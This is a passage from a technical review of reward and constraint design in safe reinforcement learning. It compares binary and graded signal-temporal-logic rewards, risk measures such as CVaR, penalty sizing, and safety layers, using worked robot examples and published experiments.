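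This corollary applies only when the agent has no other reward. Every choice the wall-scanning robot makes has a known outcome, but with a robustness weight of 0.8, its task reward still leads it to go 20 cm past the limit. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner warn that the corollary doesn't extend to random outcomes. They note that a policy with large margins and occasional violations can outscore one that always keeps the rule by a small margin, as the field outscores the path.

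### A logarithm and an average

Aksaray and colleagues' bound for their exponential step rewards (Theorem 4.2) has a similar weakness. It limits the loss compared with the best policy to about (log n)/β, or 0.05 in their longer test. That loss is measured in satisfaction probability for the binary version but in expected robustness for the graded one.

The proof drops a logarithm from inside an average, which can change the ranking of policies when outcomes are random, as in the earlier choice between a guaranteed margin and a gamble. For "always" rules, the summed reward g is also negative, so its logarithm is undefined. Using −(1/β) log(−g) avoids this, but dropping the logarithm can still change the ranking.

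If no outcome is random, the proof's step is valid and the bound stands. Otherwise, the method maximises the average of the exponentials themselves, which is a different aim from expected robustness. For a single step, this is equivalent to maximising

(1/β) log E[exp(βR)] for "eventually", and −(1/β) log E[exp(−βR)] for "always".

When R is normally distributed, these equal its mean plus β/2 times its variance for an "eventually" rule, and its mean minus the same amount for an "always" rule. The agent therefore seeks risk under the first rule and avoids it under the second.

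For example, suppose β is 50 and a robot can enter a goal only on its last step. It can either reach a depth of 0.5 with certainty or take a gamble with a 10% chance of reaching 0.6 and a 90% chance of failing by stopping 0.5 short of the goal. The gamble has about 15 times the expected reward, but its expected robustness is −0.39. This is 0.89 lower than the certain option's, a far larger loss than the theorem allows.

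Under an "always" rule, the aversion to risk can be useful. Without noise, the graded exponential reward kept the wall-scanning robot just under 8 cm from the limit. With 10 cm of noise, the robot aims for about 32 cm and crosses the limit less than once in a thousand times. But the reward mainly discourages deep violations. It ranks always crossing the limit by 1 cm above a one-in-a-thousand chance of crossing it by 50 cm, even if the robot has a full metre of clearance the rest of the time.

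The binary version has a related flaw for "eventually" rules. Each step in the goal earns about e⁵⁰ and each step outside earns 1, so the agent in effect maximises its expected number of steps in the goal. It would choose an even chance of ten steps there over one guaranteed step. In one test by Aksaray and colleagues, the policy trained on the binary version satisfied the rule 73% of the time, compared with 94% for the graded one. This gap exceeds the theorem's limit, though incomplete training could also explain it.

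### Judging a policy by its worst outcomes

One response to these reversals is to replace the average with a measure of risk. *Reactive and Risk-Aware Control for Signal Temporal Logic* (2021) classes the expected value as risk-neutral and uses two more cautious measures. Value-at-risk is a cut-off that separates the worst outcomes from the rest. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average of the outcomes beyond such a cut-off, such as the worst tenth. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2024) defines it for a cost Z and a tail share α as

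CVaR = min over t of { t + E[max(0, Z − t)] / α }.

For a safety rule, Z can be the negative of the robustness. Lindemann and colleagues apply both measures to the robustness of whole STL rules, and use them to select the least risky of four neural network controllers that keep a simulated car in its lane. Their method assesses finished controllers rather than training them. For training, *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015) makes CVaR the objective in a Markov decision process. It proves that the CVaR of the total cost equals the worst-case expected cost when an adversary can distort the transition probabilities within a budget, so minimizing CVaR also gives some protection against an inaccurate model.

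With a tail of one tenth, a robot that maximizes CVaR takes the path, because the worst tenth of trips has an average margin of −1 m on the field and 1 m on the path. But if the tail covers more than about 12% of trips, it includes enough of the 10 m margins that the robot chooses the field again.

CVaR doesn't correct the other reversal. The policy that always misses by 1 cm has a worst-tenth average of −0.01, while the policy that keeps the rule half the time has a worst-tenth average of −5, so CVaR still ranks the first policy higher. *Control Design for Risk-Based Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) describes a risk measure as covering both the probability and the severity of a violation, and here the difference in severity determines the ranking.

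How the designer uses a measure matters as much as which measure they choose. For the wall-scanning robot with 10 cm of noise, the average margin in the worst tenth of cases is about 17.5 cm below the margin the robot aims for. If the designer rewards this average with a weight of 1.1, the robot still aims for 10 cm, because the 17.5 cm gap is the same at every distance. If the designer instead requires the average to be at least zero, the robot must aim for 17.5 cm and crosses the limit about 4% of the time.

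A designer can also keep probability as the aim and require a margin for success. *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) maximises the probability that a trajectory's robustness to shifts in time is at least a chosen value δ. If the same aim were applied to distance, with δ at 1 m, the robot would choose the path, which succeeds every time, over the field, which succeeds nine times in ten. With δ at 2 m, the path would never succeed, and the robot would choose the field.

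## What have experiments comparing the two rewards found?

The calculations so far give the best policy under each reward. Training may stop before an agent finds that policy, so a reward that makes learning easier can do better in a comparison even if its best policy is no safer. An experiment that tests for hovering also needs a task that gives the agent an incentive to approach the limit and a record of how close the agent came to it, and none of the comparisons below has both.

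### Two early grid-world studies

The oldest comparison, by Jones and colleagues in 2015, uses a simulated robot that moves up, down, left or right on a grid, with some error in its heading. In a reaching test, the robot must enter a blue region within 20 time units and then stay out of blue regions for a few units. In a repeated-visit test, it must enter both a blue and a green region every 4 time units over 12 time units.

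Aksaray and colleagues ran a similar pair of tests a year later. Their robot can also move diagonally or stay put, and its chosen action succeeds 93% of the time. In one test, it must reach a corner area of a 6-by-6 grid within seven steps. In the other, it must visit each of two cells on a 4-by-4 grid within every two-step interval.

Neither study uses a separate task reward that could conflict with the rule. Each row of the table compares one policy trained on the binary reward with one trained on the graded reward.

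| Test | Training episodes | Test trajectories | Satisfaction: binary | Satisfaction: graded | Mean robustness: binary | Mean robustness: graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, reaching | 300 | 500 | 1 | 1 | 0.2287 | 0.2617 |
| Jones, repeated visits | 1,200 | 500 | 0 | 1 | −0.6432 | 0.1052 |
| Aksaray, reaching | 1,700 | 1,000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.523 | 1.497 |
| Aksaray, repeated visits | 2,000 | 500 | 0.732 | 0.936 | 0.084 | 0.422 |

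In the reaching test by Jones and colleagues, both policies followed the rule every time. Their mean margins differ by 0.033, about a third of the standard deviation between trajectories. With 500 trajectories per policy, that gap is too large to be sampling error, but two training runs on the same reward might differ by as much.

The reaching test by Aksaray and colleagues shows a much larger gap. The goal covers four cells. The one in the corner of the grid has a margin of 1.5, and the other three have a margin of 0.5. The binary mean of 0.523 implies that only about 24 of the 1,000 binary trajectories reached the corner cell, while the graded policy reached it in 997. Nearly all the other binary trajectories reached only the cells with the 0.5 margin.

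By this report's definition, only the binary agent hovered. It settled at the smallest margin that passed, although it had time to make the one diagonal move to the corner. More training would probably not have changed this, because the binary step reward is the same in every goal cell and the only reason to go deeper is to avoid slipping out again. The graded step reward is e⁵⁰ times larger in the corner than in the outer cells.

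This is still weak evidence about safety limits. An agent that has to reach a goal starts on the failing side and can first stop at the boundary, whereas an agent that has to avoid something usually starts on the safe side and may never approach the limit. One deep visit is also enough for a high score under an "eventually" rule, while a safety margin has to last for the whole trajectory. Finally, going deeper had no drawback for the agent in this test.

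### Near misses in the repeated-visit test

In the second test by Aksaray and colleagues, each region is a single cell, so every successful trajectory has a robustness of exactly 0.5 and no policy can hover just inside the limit. The failures are more informative, because the published averages nearly determine how many were near misses.

The binary policy failed in 134 of 500 trajectories and the graded policy in 32. Given the reported means, these failures must have averaged −1.05 for the binary policy and −0.72 for the graded policy. The smallest possible failure is −0.5, meaning the robot got as close as a neighbouring cell in its worst interval. If no failure was worse than −1.5, the binary policy had 60 failures of −0.5 and the graded policy had 25. If failures could be as severe as the grid permits, those counts would be at most 97 and 28.

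| | Binary | Graded |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in 500 trajectories | 134 | 32 |
| Average robustness of failures | −1.05 | −0.72 |
| Failures by one cell | 60 to 97 | 25 to 28 |

A failure under the graded reward was therefore more likely to be a near miss, as one would expect if partial credit moves a failing agent closer to the limit. But the graded policy failed so much less often that it had fewer near misses in total. The comparison used only one trained policy per reward and a rule about visiting places, so it is weak evidence of how often a graded reward would produce near misses beside a hazard.

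Low margins also appeared under the graded reward. In the repeated-visit test by Jones and colleagues, the graded policy kept the rule every time, but its mean robustness was only 0.1052, with a standard deviation of 0.0742, so many of its trajectories must have come close to failing. If the regions are unit squares, as in the paper's introductory example, the centre of a region has a margin of 0.5. The low margins don't show that the policy was hovering at the limit, because robustness depends on the worst interval in each trajectory, and a robot with an unreliable heading can't pass through the centre on every visit. The largest average margin this robot could have achieved is unknown.

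### Partial credit as a guide to search

In the repeated-visit test by Jones and colleagues, the binary reward had a satisfaction rate of 0, as the first table shows. The rule was possible to keep, since the graded policy kept it in every trial. The best policy under the binary reward must therefore keep it at least as often, but the agent didn't find that policy. Jones and colleagues point this out, noting that the theory guarantees a good result only with an infinite number of learning trials.

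Both early papers attribute the gap to the guidance from partial credit, which they call a "directed search". If the robot moves back and forth between the two regions but arrives slightly late once, the binary reward gives it the same score as wandering at random. The graded reward gives it a higher score, so the agent can repeat the behavior and improve on it.

Partial credit matters more when random choices rarely succeed. If a rule requires ten correct moves in a row and the agent has four moves to choose from each time, random choices succeed about once in a million episodes. An agent choosing randomly for 1,200 episodes would have roughly a 0.1% chance of ever receiving a binary reward. If random choices succeeded once in ten episodes, partial credit would make little difference because the binary agent would have plenty of successes to learn from. That fits the two reaching tests,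 in which both rewards led to almost perfect satisfaction.

The rapid decline in random exploration may have worsened the binary agent's results in the repeated-visit test. Jones and colleagues set the probability of a random action to 0.9ᵗ at iteration t. If an iteration is an episode, this falls below 1% after 44 of the 1,200 episodes. In their reaching test, the probability was 0.995ᵗ, which is still 22% at the end of training. Once random actions became rare, a binary agent that hadn't yet succeeded had to rely on its own steering errors to discover anything new. A slower decline might have narrowed the gap between the two agents, but the paper doesn't try one on the repeated-visit task.

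The binary agent in the later study did better, at 73%. It may have helped that Aksaray and colleagues apply the verdict at every step, so the agent earns more reward when it breaks the rule less often. However, the two repeated-visit tests differ in too many other ways to attribute the gap between 0 and 73% to this alone.

Directed search affects how agents learn, so its effect should shrink as training continues. It matters for hovering only if training stops early, and in both repeated-visit tests the graded agent was ahead after the same number of episodes. The difference between the outer cells and the corner in the reaching test should remain, because there the choice of reward changes which policy is best. Only an effect on the best policy can show that one reward leads agents to hover in the long run.

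### Graded and Boolean monitors

*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) reports a broader comparison across twelve simulated tasks. It uses a temporal logic similar to STL, but each condition has a value between 0 and 1 instead of a signed margin. A monitor, a small automaton that follows the trajectory, turns a formula into a reward at each step. The Boolean monitor uses true-or-false conditions, and the quantitative monitor uses the graded values.

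In their version of the cart-pole task, the pole must always stay within 0.209 radians (12°) of upright. The graded value for balance is 1 when the pole is upright, falls to 0 at the limit and stays at 0 beyond it. This rewards the agent for keeping the pole further from the limit but gives no partial credit for slightly exceeding it, the reverse of a hinge penalty. Once the agent breaks a safety rule, the monitor replaces all later rewards with a fixed penalty, so the agent can't make up for the violation by doing well elsewhere.

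Adalat and Belardinelli measured success with a task-completion score that the agent didn't see during training. They calculated it at the end of each episode and averaged it over all the training episodes, so it reflects both how fast the agent learned and how well it finally performed. For most of the continuous-motion tasks, they trained the agent ten times for 500,000 steps; for the pendulum, they used a million steps. On the grid tasks, they ran 500 repeats of 2,000 episodes.

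The quantitative monitor scored higher on eleven of the twelve tasks. The table shows eight of them and lists differences between the monitors that affect the comparison.

| Task | Boolean | Quantitative | How the conditions differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 4.84% | 94.77% | Quantitative version adds a reward for speed and a larger weight on the goal |
| Pendulum | 45.03% | 72.11% | Boolean conditions require exact values |
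| Bipedal Walker | 7.43% | 14.43% | Boolean conditions are about 100 times narrower |
| Cartpole | 30.92% | 33.34% | Same limit on the pole; only the quantitative version rewards progress towards the goal |
| Sokoban | 52.00% | 53.15% | Only the quantitative version separates a box against a wall from one in a corner |
| Island Navigation | 76.37% | 76.72% | Neither version grades distance |
| Cliff Walking | 84.38% | 84.95% | Neither version grades distance |
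| Frozen Lake | 62.16% | 58.96% | Neither version grades distance |

The largest gains are the hardest to attribute to partial credit, because the two monitors also differed in other ways. In Acrobot, where the agent swings a two-link arm up to a target height, the quantitative monitor had an additional reward for upward speed. In Bipedal Walker, the graded value for being upright reaches 0 at a lean of 0.4 radians, or 23°, but the Boolean condition is true only within 0.004 radians, or about a quarter of a degree. The two monitors in effect had different limits, and the Boolean one was nearly impossible for a walking robot to satisfy.

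In Frozen Lake, both monitors use the same true-or-false conditions, yet the Boolean one scored 3.2 points higher, with a confidence interval of only 0.1 points on each score. This gives a rough idea of how much scores can differ for reasons other than graded rewards. The quantitative monitor's gains in Cartpole and Sokoban are smaller than that. The agent's rewards also didn't always stabilise sooner under the quantitative monitor. In the three tasks from a set of safety grid worlds, they stabilised later, for example after 103 episodes instead of 71 in Sokoban.

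Cartpole is the most relevant task because moving the cart to its goal requires leaning the pole. The reward gives balance a weight of 4 and the goal a weight of 2. Under the quantitative monitor, the balance reward depends on the worst lean so far, so leaning the pole halfway to its limit once lowers the reward by 2 per step for the rest of the episode. Being at the goal adds the same amount per step, so an agent that reached the goal quickly would have no reason to lean the pole beyond about 6° to get there. Under the Boolean monitor, leaning the pole up to 12° doesn't lower the reward. If both agents found their best policies, the one trained with the Boolean monitor should come closer to the limit.

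The published score can't confirm this, because it averages the balance value and the progress towards the goal. An agent would score about 33% whether it left the cart at the start with the pole 4° from upright or moved the cart two-thirds of the way to the goal with the pole at its limit. The agents also hadn't settled on a policy by the end of training, as none of the rewards tested on Cartpole met the paper's criterion for convergence.

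Adalat and Belardinelli also describe how grading can draw an agent towards a hazard. In Cliff Walking, the agent crosses a grid to a goal in the bottom right corner, with a cliff along the bottom edge. Rewarding the agent for being close to the goal didn't improve on the Boolean monitor, probably because many of the highly rewarded cells are next to the cliff, so the agent was encouraged to explore there. They went back to true-or-false conditions for this task. The partial credit was for progress on the task, not for safety, so it could draw an agent to the cliff even if the safety reward were binary.

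### A comparison that changes only the grading

Bozkurt and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison between the graded and discrete versions of their reward machine. The two versions had the same memory, learning algorithm and rule, and differed only in their use of the margin.

Bozkurt and colleagues tested both rewards on a cart-pole and four simulated robot arms or hands. The easier rule is the one described earlier, with targets above 3 and below −3 and safety limits at −6 and 6. In each task, it applies to a single position, rescaled to fit these numbers. A harder version also requires the agent to return to between −2 and 2 within 30 steps of each visit to a target. They trained each agent for 400,000 steps, with five random seeds, and tested the policies on 100 episodes after every 5,000 steps. They removed the tasks' original rewards so that only the rule would guide learning.

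Both versions soon reached a satisfaction rate of 1 on the easier rule and were at or near the best possible rate on the harder one. Robustness was usually higher with the graded version. Bozkurt and colleagues conclude that the discrete version may be enough for an agent to learn to keep the rule, while the graded version encourages larger margins.

This result is expected from the structure of the rewards. The graded machine gives full credit only to trajectories that keep a margin of at least one unit at every target and safety limit, so their robustness is at least 1, out of a maximum of 1.5. The discrete machine does not require this margin. It is harder to tell how large the actual difference is, because the paper shows the results only as curves, smoothed with a filter that first takes the highest of several neighbouring values.

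Bozkurt and colleagues also set every negative robustness to zero before averaging. This hides near misses, because a trajectory that broke the rule by 0.01 counts the same as one that broke it by 5. But it makes the remaining difference easier to interpret, because the average equals the satisfaction rate multiplied by the mean margin of the successful trajectories. When both versions keep the rule almost every time, a higher average must mean that the successes had larger margins, since shallower failures can't raise it.

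The larger margin does not necessarily mean that the agent stayed farther from the safety limit. If the position peaks at 3.1, just inside the upper target, the robustness is at most 0.1, even though the position stayed 2.9 from the limit. A peak of 5.9 also gives a robustness of at most 0.1, because the position came within 0.1 of the limit. No task reward pulled the position outwards, so an agent trained on the discrete version could well have low robustness because it turned back as soon as it touched the target. Reporting the margin for each part of the rule would have shown whether this happened.

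The experiment also bears on the directed-search explanation. Bozkurt and colleagues trained other agents with a graded reward based on the rule's robustness, updated at every step. Some of these agents could see their last 5, 50 or 500 positions, and others used a neural network with built-in memory. Despite the graded reward, they satisfied the easier rule less often than agents trained with the discrete machine in four of the five environments, and they did much worse on the harder rule than on the easier one. An agent can therefore learn a long rule without partial credit for distance if its reward and memory track its progress in other ways. However, the discrete machine still rewards the agent at every step that it stays on track to satisfy the rule, which gives it far more guidance than a single reward at the end.

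That separates how often a reward is given from whether it depends on distance to the safety limit or only on the safe-or-unsafe verdict. The early studies partly combined these two properties. The binary reward of Jones and colleagues was rare and did not depend on distance, so either property could have been responsible when it failed.

### Tubes without a binary baseline

Jagabathula and colleagues tested their graded tube reward in one case each for a wheeled robot, a cart-pole and a spacecraft, and they report no agents trained on a binary reward. Training took about an hour for the wheeled robot and 15 minutes for each of the others. The paper plots trajectories but doesn't report how often the agents satisfied their rules. The experiments therefore show that a graded reward can train an agent on a complicated rule, but not whether a binary reward would have done worse or left the agent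 closer to the limit.

The cart briefly left its tube between the tenth and twelfth seconds, when the rule required it to stay between 4 and 5. Jagabathula and colleagues state that the run satisfied the rule overall. Leaving the tube at the most demanding moment is compatible with a reward that lets good steps offset bad ones, but the cart's limited force or unfinished training could equally explain it. One run isn't enough to tell which cause was responsible.

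In the spacecraft case, the trained agent and a controller derived by mathematical analysis both kept close to the middle of similar tubes, but only the agent stayed within the limit on the craft's control input. Jagabathula and colleagues had built that limit into the range of actions available to the agent, not into the reward, so the agent could use the maximum input but never exceed it. Its compliance therefore isn't evidence that graded rewards train agents to obey a limit.

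### The missing experiment

A direct test of hovering would train the same agent on the same rule under a binary penalty, a hinge penalty and full robustness, with a task reward that increases towards the limit. The wall-scanning robot would be suitable if it had realistic movement and some noise. Training would have to continue until the margin and the task reward stopped changing. Each safety reward would need perhaps ten separate runs, since two policies trained on the same reward can differ. Half the runs could start near the limit and half far from it, to test whether the agent's final position depends on where it started.

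The main result should be the distribution of the lowest margin in each trajectory. An experimenter could use it to count the trajectories that keep the rule by less than 5 cm, break it by less than 5 cm, or break it by more. Comparing rare events takes large samples, so an experiment needs roughly 1,100 test trajectories per policy to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between near-miss rates of 2% and 4%. That is about twice as many as most of the early grid-world tests used.

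Switching the rewards after training would help show whether the agents behave differently because the rewards have different best policies or because of how the agents learned. Suppose the robot trained on full robustness keeps 50 cm from the wall's safety limit. If it moves up to the limit when training continues on a binary penalty, and backs away again when robustness returns, the rewards themselves determine its position. If it stays at 50 cm after each switch, either the further training was too short or the original difference came from how the agent had searched.

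Experimenters need to choose the weights as carefully as the measurements. In the one-decision example, with 10 cm of noise and the weights from the earlier table, about 2% of outcomes would be near misses of under 5 cm with the binary penalty, 9% with full robustness and 20% with the hinge. Other weights would give a different ranking, so a fairer test would first adjust them until all three rewards led to the same margin. In the earlier example, the weights that gave a margin of 19.5 cm were 2 for the binary penalty, 1.195 for full robustness and about 47 for the hinge.

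The experimenter could then double the noise and train the agents again without changing the weights. The rewards now lead to clearly different behaviour:

| Reward, matched at 10 cm of noise | Margin aimed for at 20 cm of noise | Share of outcomes over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Full robustness | 19.5 cm | 16% |
| Binary penalty | 30 cm | 6.7% |
| Hinge penalty | 38 cm | 2.9% |

The hinge did worst with the earlier weights but does best here, because a weight large enough to hold the robot 19.5 cm back heavily penalizes the deeper violations caused by extra noise. Without retraining, all three agents would keep aiming for 19.5 cm and cross the limit 16% of the time.

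## Which reward and constraint designs keep a margin?

A designer who wants an agent to keep a margin from a safety limit can most simply change the limit itself. The designer can also change the penalty, the training data or the controller that carries out the agent's actions.

### Moving the limit

If the wall rule requires a margin of at least δ instead of zero, a strong binary or hinge penalty holds the robot at δ, just as it held it at the original limit. The penalties have to be larger, because the robot gives up more task reward per metre when it stands further out. With δ at 20 cm, the hinge needs a weight of at least 1.2 instead of 1, and the binary penalty has to exceed 0.72 instead of 0.5. (A hinge on the tightened limit is the same as robustness capped at δ, apart from a constant.)

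The robot still hovers, but far enough from the original limit that a small error no longer crosses it. This helps only if the margin δ is larger than the errors in sensing and control.

For example, suppose the robot's position varies around its aim with a standard deviation of 8 cm, and its distance sensor has an error with a standard deviation of 6 cm. If both errors are normally distributed, independent of each other and drawn afresh at each step, their combined standard deviation is √(8² + 6²) = 10 cm. If the designer will accept a violation in 1% of ten-step jobs, the chance of a violation at each step can be at most 1 − 0.99^(1/10), or about 0.1%. A normal variable falls more than 3.09 standard deviations below its mean about that often, so δ has to be 3.09 × 10 cm, or about 31 cm. The task reward drops from −0.50 per step at the original limit to −0.86 at the new one.

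This calculation assumes that the robot aims for the new limit, but it may not. Suppose the same errors occur during training, and a hinge with a weight of 1.5 penalizes the robot whenever its true margin is below 31 cm. As in the earlier noise example, the hinge is too weak, and the robot earns the most reward by aiming for only 22 cm. About 13% of jobs would then break the original rule. A weight of about 2.6 would make the robot aim for the full 31 cm. Even then, if the errors doubled after training, 47% of jobs would break the rule.

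Designers can also require a margin in time, as *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning* does. In one task, a simulated warehouse robot had to reach a storage area by a deadline and stay there for two steps. The required margin, δ, was a delay of 2 steps. Of 1,000 test trajectories, 96.7% met the task's requirements, and 96.3% did so with at least two steps to spare. The average margin was 8.8 steps, far more than δ. The robot had no incentive to settle at δ, because nothing in the task rewarded a late arrival and each extra step in the storage area earned more reward.

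In a harder task, the robot had to visit two loading stations every three steps, with δ set to 1. It kept the rule in 64.8% of trajectories, but only 55.0% could have absorbed a one-step delay. So about one in seven successful trajectories had no margin, even though the policy was trained to keep one. The paper doesn't include a policy trained without δ, so we can't tell from it how much the requirement helped.

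### Raising the penalty

Another option is to leave the limit in place and penalize violations more heavily. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, calculate how large the penalty for an unsafe state must be for the best policy to minimise the chance of reaching it, whatever the task rewards. Their analysis covers tasks in which an unsafe state ends the episode, such as falling into lava. They call the threshold the Minmax penalty:

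min{R_min, (R_min − R_max) · D/C}.

R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest step rewards. D, the diameter, is the largest expected number of steps before an episode ends, over all starting states and all policies that eventually finish. C, the controllability, measures how much the agent's choices affect its safety. Each pair of policies has a starting state where their chances of ending safely differ most, and C is the smallest of these differences across all pairs. It is 1 in a deterministic task and approaches 0 as chance increasingly determines the outcome.

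The product (R_max − R_min) · D is roughly the most task reward an agent could gain or lose in an episode. Dividing by C accounts for the possibility that a careful policy may be only slightly safer. Suppose a risky route has a 2% chance of ending in lava, and a careful route has a 1% chance but takes 20 more steps, each of which reduces the reward by 0.1. The careful route gives up 2 units of reward to lower the risk by one percentage point, so it is better only if the penalty exceeds 200.

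In the paper's simplest example, an agent can reach an unsafe state in one step or a goal in two, and each step gives a reward of −1. If entering the unsafe state gives the same −1, the agent does best to end the episode there. With no randomness, the formula sets the reward for entering the unsafe state at −2, which makes the two routes equally good.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues state that any reward below this threshold makes the best policy safe and any reward above it makes the best policy unsafe. The second claim is too strong. Suppose an agent can step straight to a goal worth 1 or straight into lava, and rewards otherwise range from 0 to 1. The formula gives −1, but a reward of −0.5 for the lava is enough to make the agent choose the goal. The Minmax penalty is better understood as a penalty large enough for any task reward in the given range, though many tasks need a smaller one.

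Once a binary penalty is large enough to prevent deliberate violations, increasing it adds margin only if there is noise. The table shows the binary penalty that would make the wall-scanning robot reach a given violation rate with 10 cm of noise.

| Chance of a violation at each step | Margin the robot aims for | Binary penalty needed | Task reward at that margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23 cm | 4.6 | −0.76 |
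| 0.1% | 31 cm | 39 | −0.86 |
| 0.01% | 37 cm | 347 | −0.94 |

Each tenfold reduction in violations lowers task reward by less than the one before, but requires a penalty eight or nine times larger. Large penalties can also slow learning. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested penalties from 0 to 5 in a small grid world with lava, where a random move replaced the agent's chosen move a quarter of the time. Small penalties produced unsafe policies, and agents took longer to learn with large ones.

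One likely reason is that rare, heavy penalties make the reward noisier. With a penalty of 39 and a 0.1% chance of a violation, the standard deviation of the penalty at each step is about 1.2, compared with 0.3 for a penalty of 2 and the 2.6% violation rate it produces. With the larger penalty, the agent would need about 15 times as many samples to detect the same difference in average reward. A single accident can also distort early estimates. At the learning rate of 0.1 used in the grid world, one fall with a penalty of 5 lowers the estimated value of an action by 0.5, while the goal is worth only 1.

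An agent usually can't calculate D and C, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues have it estimate the penalty as it learns. It records the highest and lowest values it has estimated for any state and uses the difference as the penalty. In the grid world, the penalty grew when the agent's moves became less reliable, and the agent took longer, safer routes.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach goals without touching hazards, where any collision ended the episode. Their agent failed far less often than an unconstrained algorithm and two constrained ones with a cost budget of zero, though it earned less reward. They report these results only in graphs. They describe the agent's policies as very risk-averse, which suggests that the robot kept a margin, but they did not measure its distance from the hazards.

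### Penalties that begin before the limit

A hinge penalty has no effect until the agent reaches the limit. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, extend the penalty to the safe side in an algorithm called IP3O. If x is the expected cost minus the cost budget, the penalty is a weight η times

- x, if x is zero or more
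- α(exp(x/α) − 1), if x is negative.

Above the budget, this expression works like a hinge. Below the budget, it turns negative and rewards the agent for lowering the cost further, but the reward levels off at ηα. Hazra and colleagues chose this shape over a straight line because a constant reward for extra safety could lead the agent to give up on its task.

The policy settles where the penalty's slope, η·exp(x/α), equals the task reward gained per unit of cost. If that gain is λ and η is larger than λ, the expected cost ends up α·ln(η/λ) below the budget. In the experiments, η was 20 and the budget was 25. If λ were 1, the policy would settle about 0.3 below the budget for α = 0.1, 1.5 below for α = 0.5, and 3 below for α = 1.

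This reserve appears to contradict the paper's theorem that IP3O has the same best policies as the original constrained problem whenever η is large enough. The boundary optimality theorem implies that the best policy for the constrained problem often uses the whole budget. The proof that IP3O shares these policies relies on an inequality that fails just inside the budget. With η at 20, λ at 1, α at 0.5 and a cost 0.5 below the budget, the weighted penalty would have to be at least −0.5, but it is −6.3. In a later proof, Hazra and colleagues acknowledge that the policy keeps lowering its cost inside the budget and that this limits its reward.

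They compared IP3O with eight constrained algorithms on robot tasks from three benchmarks, again reporting the results as graphs. IP3O had the smallest violations overall on two of the benchmarks, where α was 0.5 or 1. On the third, where α was 0.1, it often exceeded the budget and did slightly worse than the best algorithm. Some competitors earned more reward in individual tasks but exceeded the budget to do so. In a separate test with two running robots, lowering α from 0.5 to 0.1 raised the reward and led to frequent violations, while raising it above 0.5 brought little benefit. This fits the calculation, since an algorithm that has to estimate its own cost can easily lose a reserve of 0.3.

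The reserve is in expected cost, so to keep a physical margin, the designer would have to apply the same curve to distance. With this penalty and α set to 10 cm, the wall-scanning robot would keep a margin of about 4 cm at a weight of 1.5 and about 27 cm at a weight of 20. The margin grows roughly in proportion to α but only slowly with the weight.

### Training on the whole safe region

Some agents learn from recorded trajectories, without acting in the environment during training. One popular method trains a neural network to predict the next action from the recent history and two numbers, the reward still to be earned and the cost still to come. After training, the designer sets the cost number to the budget. The network then imitates recorded trajectories with about that cost, so the designer is in effect telling it to use up the budget.

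In *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Su, Peng and colleagues (2025) first remove every trajectory that exceeds the cost budget. They then add a constant to the remaining-cost values in each trajectory they keep, so that every trajectory starts at the budget. With a budget of 10, the values for a trajectory that cost 2 run from 10 to 8 instead of from 2 to 0. The network therefore learns to treat a starting value of 10 as allowing any total cost up to 10.

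The agent's safety cost now depends on the recorded trajectories. If four equally common trajectories have costs of 1, 4, 7 and 10, an agent that imitates all of them has an average cost of 5.5. But the designer also specifies a target reward. If only the trajectory with a cost of 10 reached that target, the agent has reason to imitate that one and use the whole budget again.

Su and colleagues tested the method on 38 tasks, with three budgets per task. The table compares it with Constrained Decision Transformer, which uses the original cost numbers, and with plain imitation of the safe trajectories. Costs are divided by the budget, so a cost of 1 means the agent used exactly its budget. Rewards are also normalized.

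| Benchmark | Original cost numbers: reward, cost | Plain imitation of safe data: reward, cost | Boundary-to-Region: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gymnasium | 0.54, 1.06 | 0.34, 0.75 | 0.42, 0.73 |
| Bullet Safety Gym | 0.68, 1.04 | 0.52, 0.82 | 0.62, 0.50 |
| MetaDrive (driving) | 0.42, 0.80 | 0.18, 0.58 | 0.72, 0.62 |

Boundary-to-Region kept its average cost within the budget in 35 of the 38 tasks. It earned less reward than the method with the original cost numbers on the two robot benchmarks, but more on the driving tasks. Plain imitation also stayed under budget on average, so removing the unsafe trajectories may account for much of the safety, with the adjusted numbers helping the agent earn more reward. But in a test on nine tasks, leaving out the adjustment raised the cost in nearly every task without changing the reward.

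All three failures were on tasks in which a robot moves in a circle near a boundary. In the recordings for these tasks, high rewards came with high costs, which is when a target reward would draw the agent back to the budget.

One small driving example comes closer to measuring a physical margin. A car received a reward for speed but a penalty for exceeding 10. A network trained only on trajectories at the limit kept overcorrecting and often went too fast, while one trained on the whole safe region stayed below 10.

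Su and colleagues report that a simpler remedy, training the original method with a lower budget, gave an unstable balance between safety and reward. Their theorem limits the chance of exceeding the budget, but it assumes that the agent already plans to stay below it. The proof also has a gap, because its last step shows only that the cost is probably no more than slightly above the budget.

### Correcting the agent's actions

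The designs so far change what the agent learns. A safety layer instead changes what it does. In the version introduced by Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, the policy proposes an action, and the layer makes the smallest change that keeps a measured quantity c at or below its limit L in the next step. A neural network, trained beforehand on random actions, predicts the next value as c + g·a, where a is the action and g describes how strongly the action affects c. If the policy proposes a₀ and only one limit is at risk, the corrected action is

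a₀ − g · max(0, c + g·a₀ − L)/(g·g).

Suppose the wall-scanning robot has a margin of 5 cm and proposes to drive towards the wall at 30 cm per second for half a second, which would take it 10 cm past the limit. The layer slows it to 10 cm per second, which takes it exactly to the limit. Because the layer makes the smallest possible change, it leaves safe actions alone and adjusts unsafe ones only enough to keep the robot within the limit. An agent whose task rewards moving closer to the wall therefore ends up at the limit and stays there.

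To stop exactly at the limit, the robot must also be able to brake in time. A robot moving at 0.5 m/s needs 12.5 cm to stop if its brakes slow it by 1 m/s each second. Dalal and colleagues allowed for this in their simulations by requiring a small distance from each boundary, which again tightens the limit.

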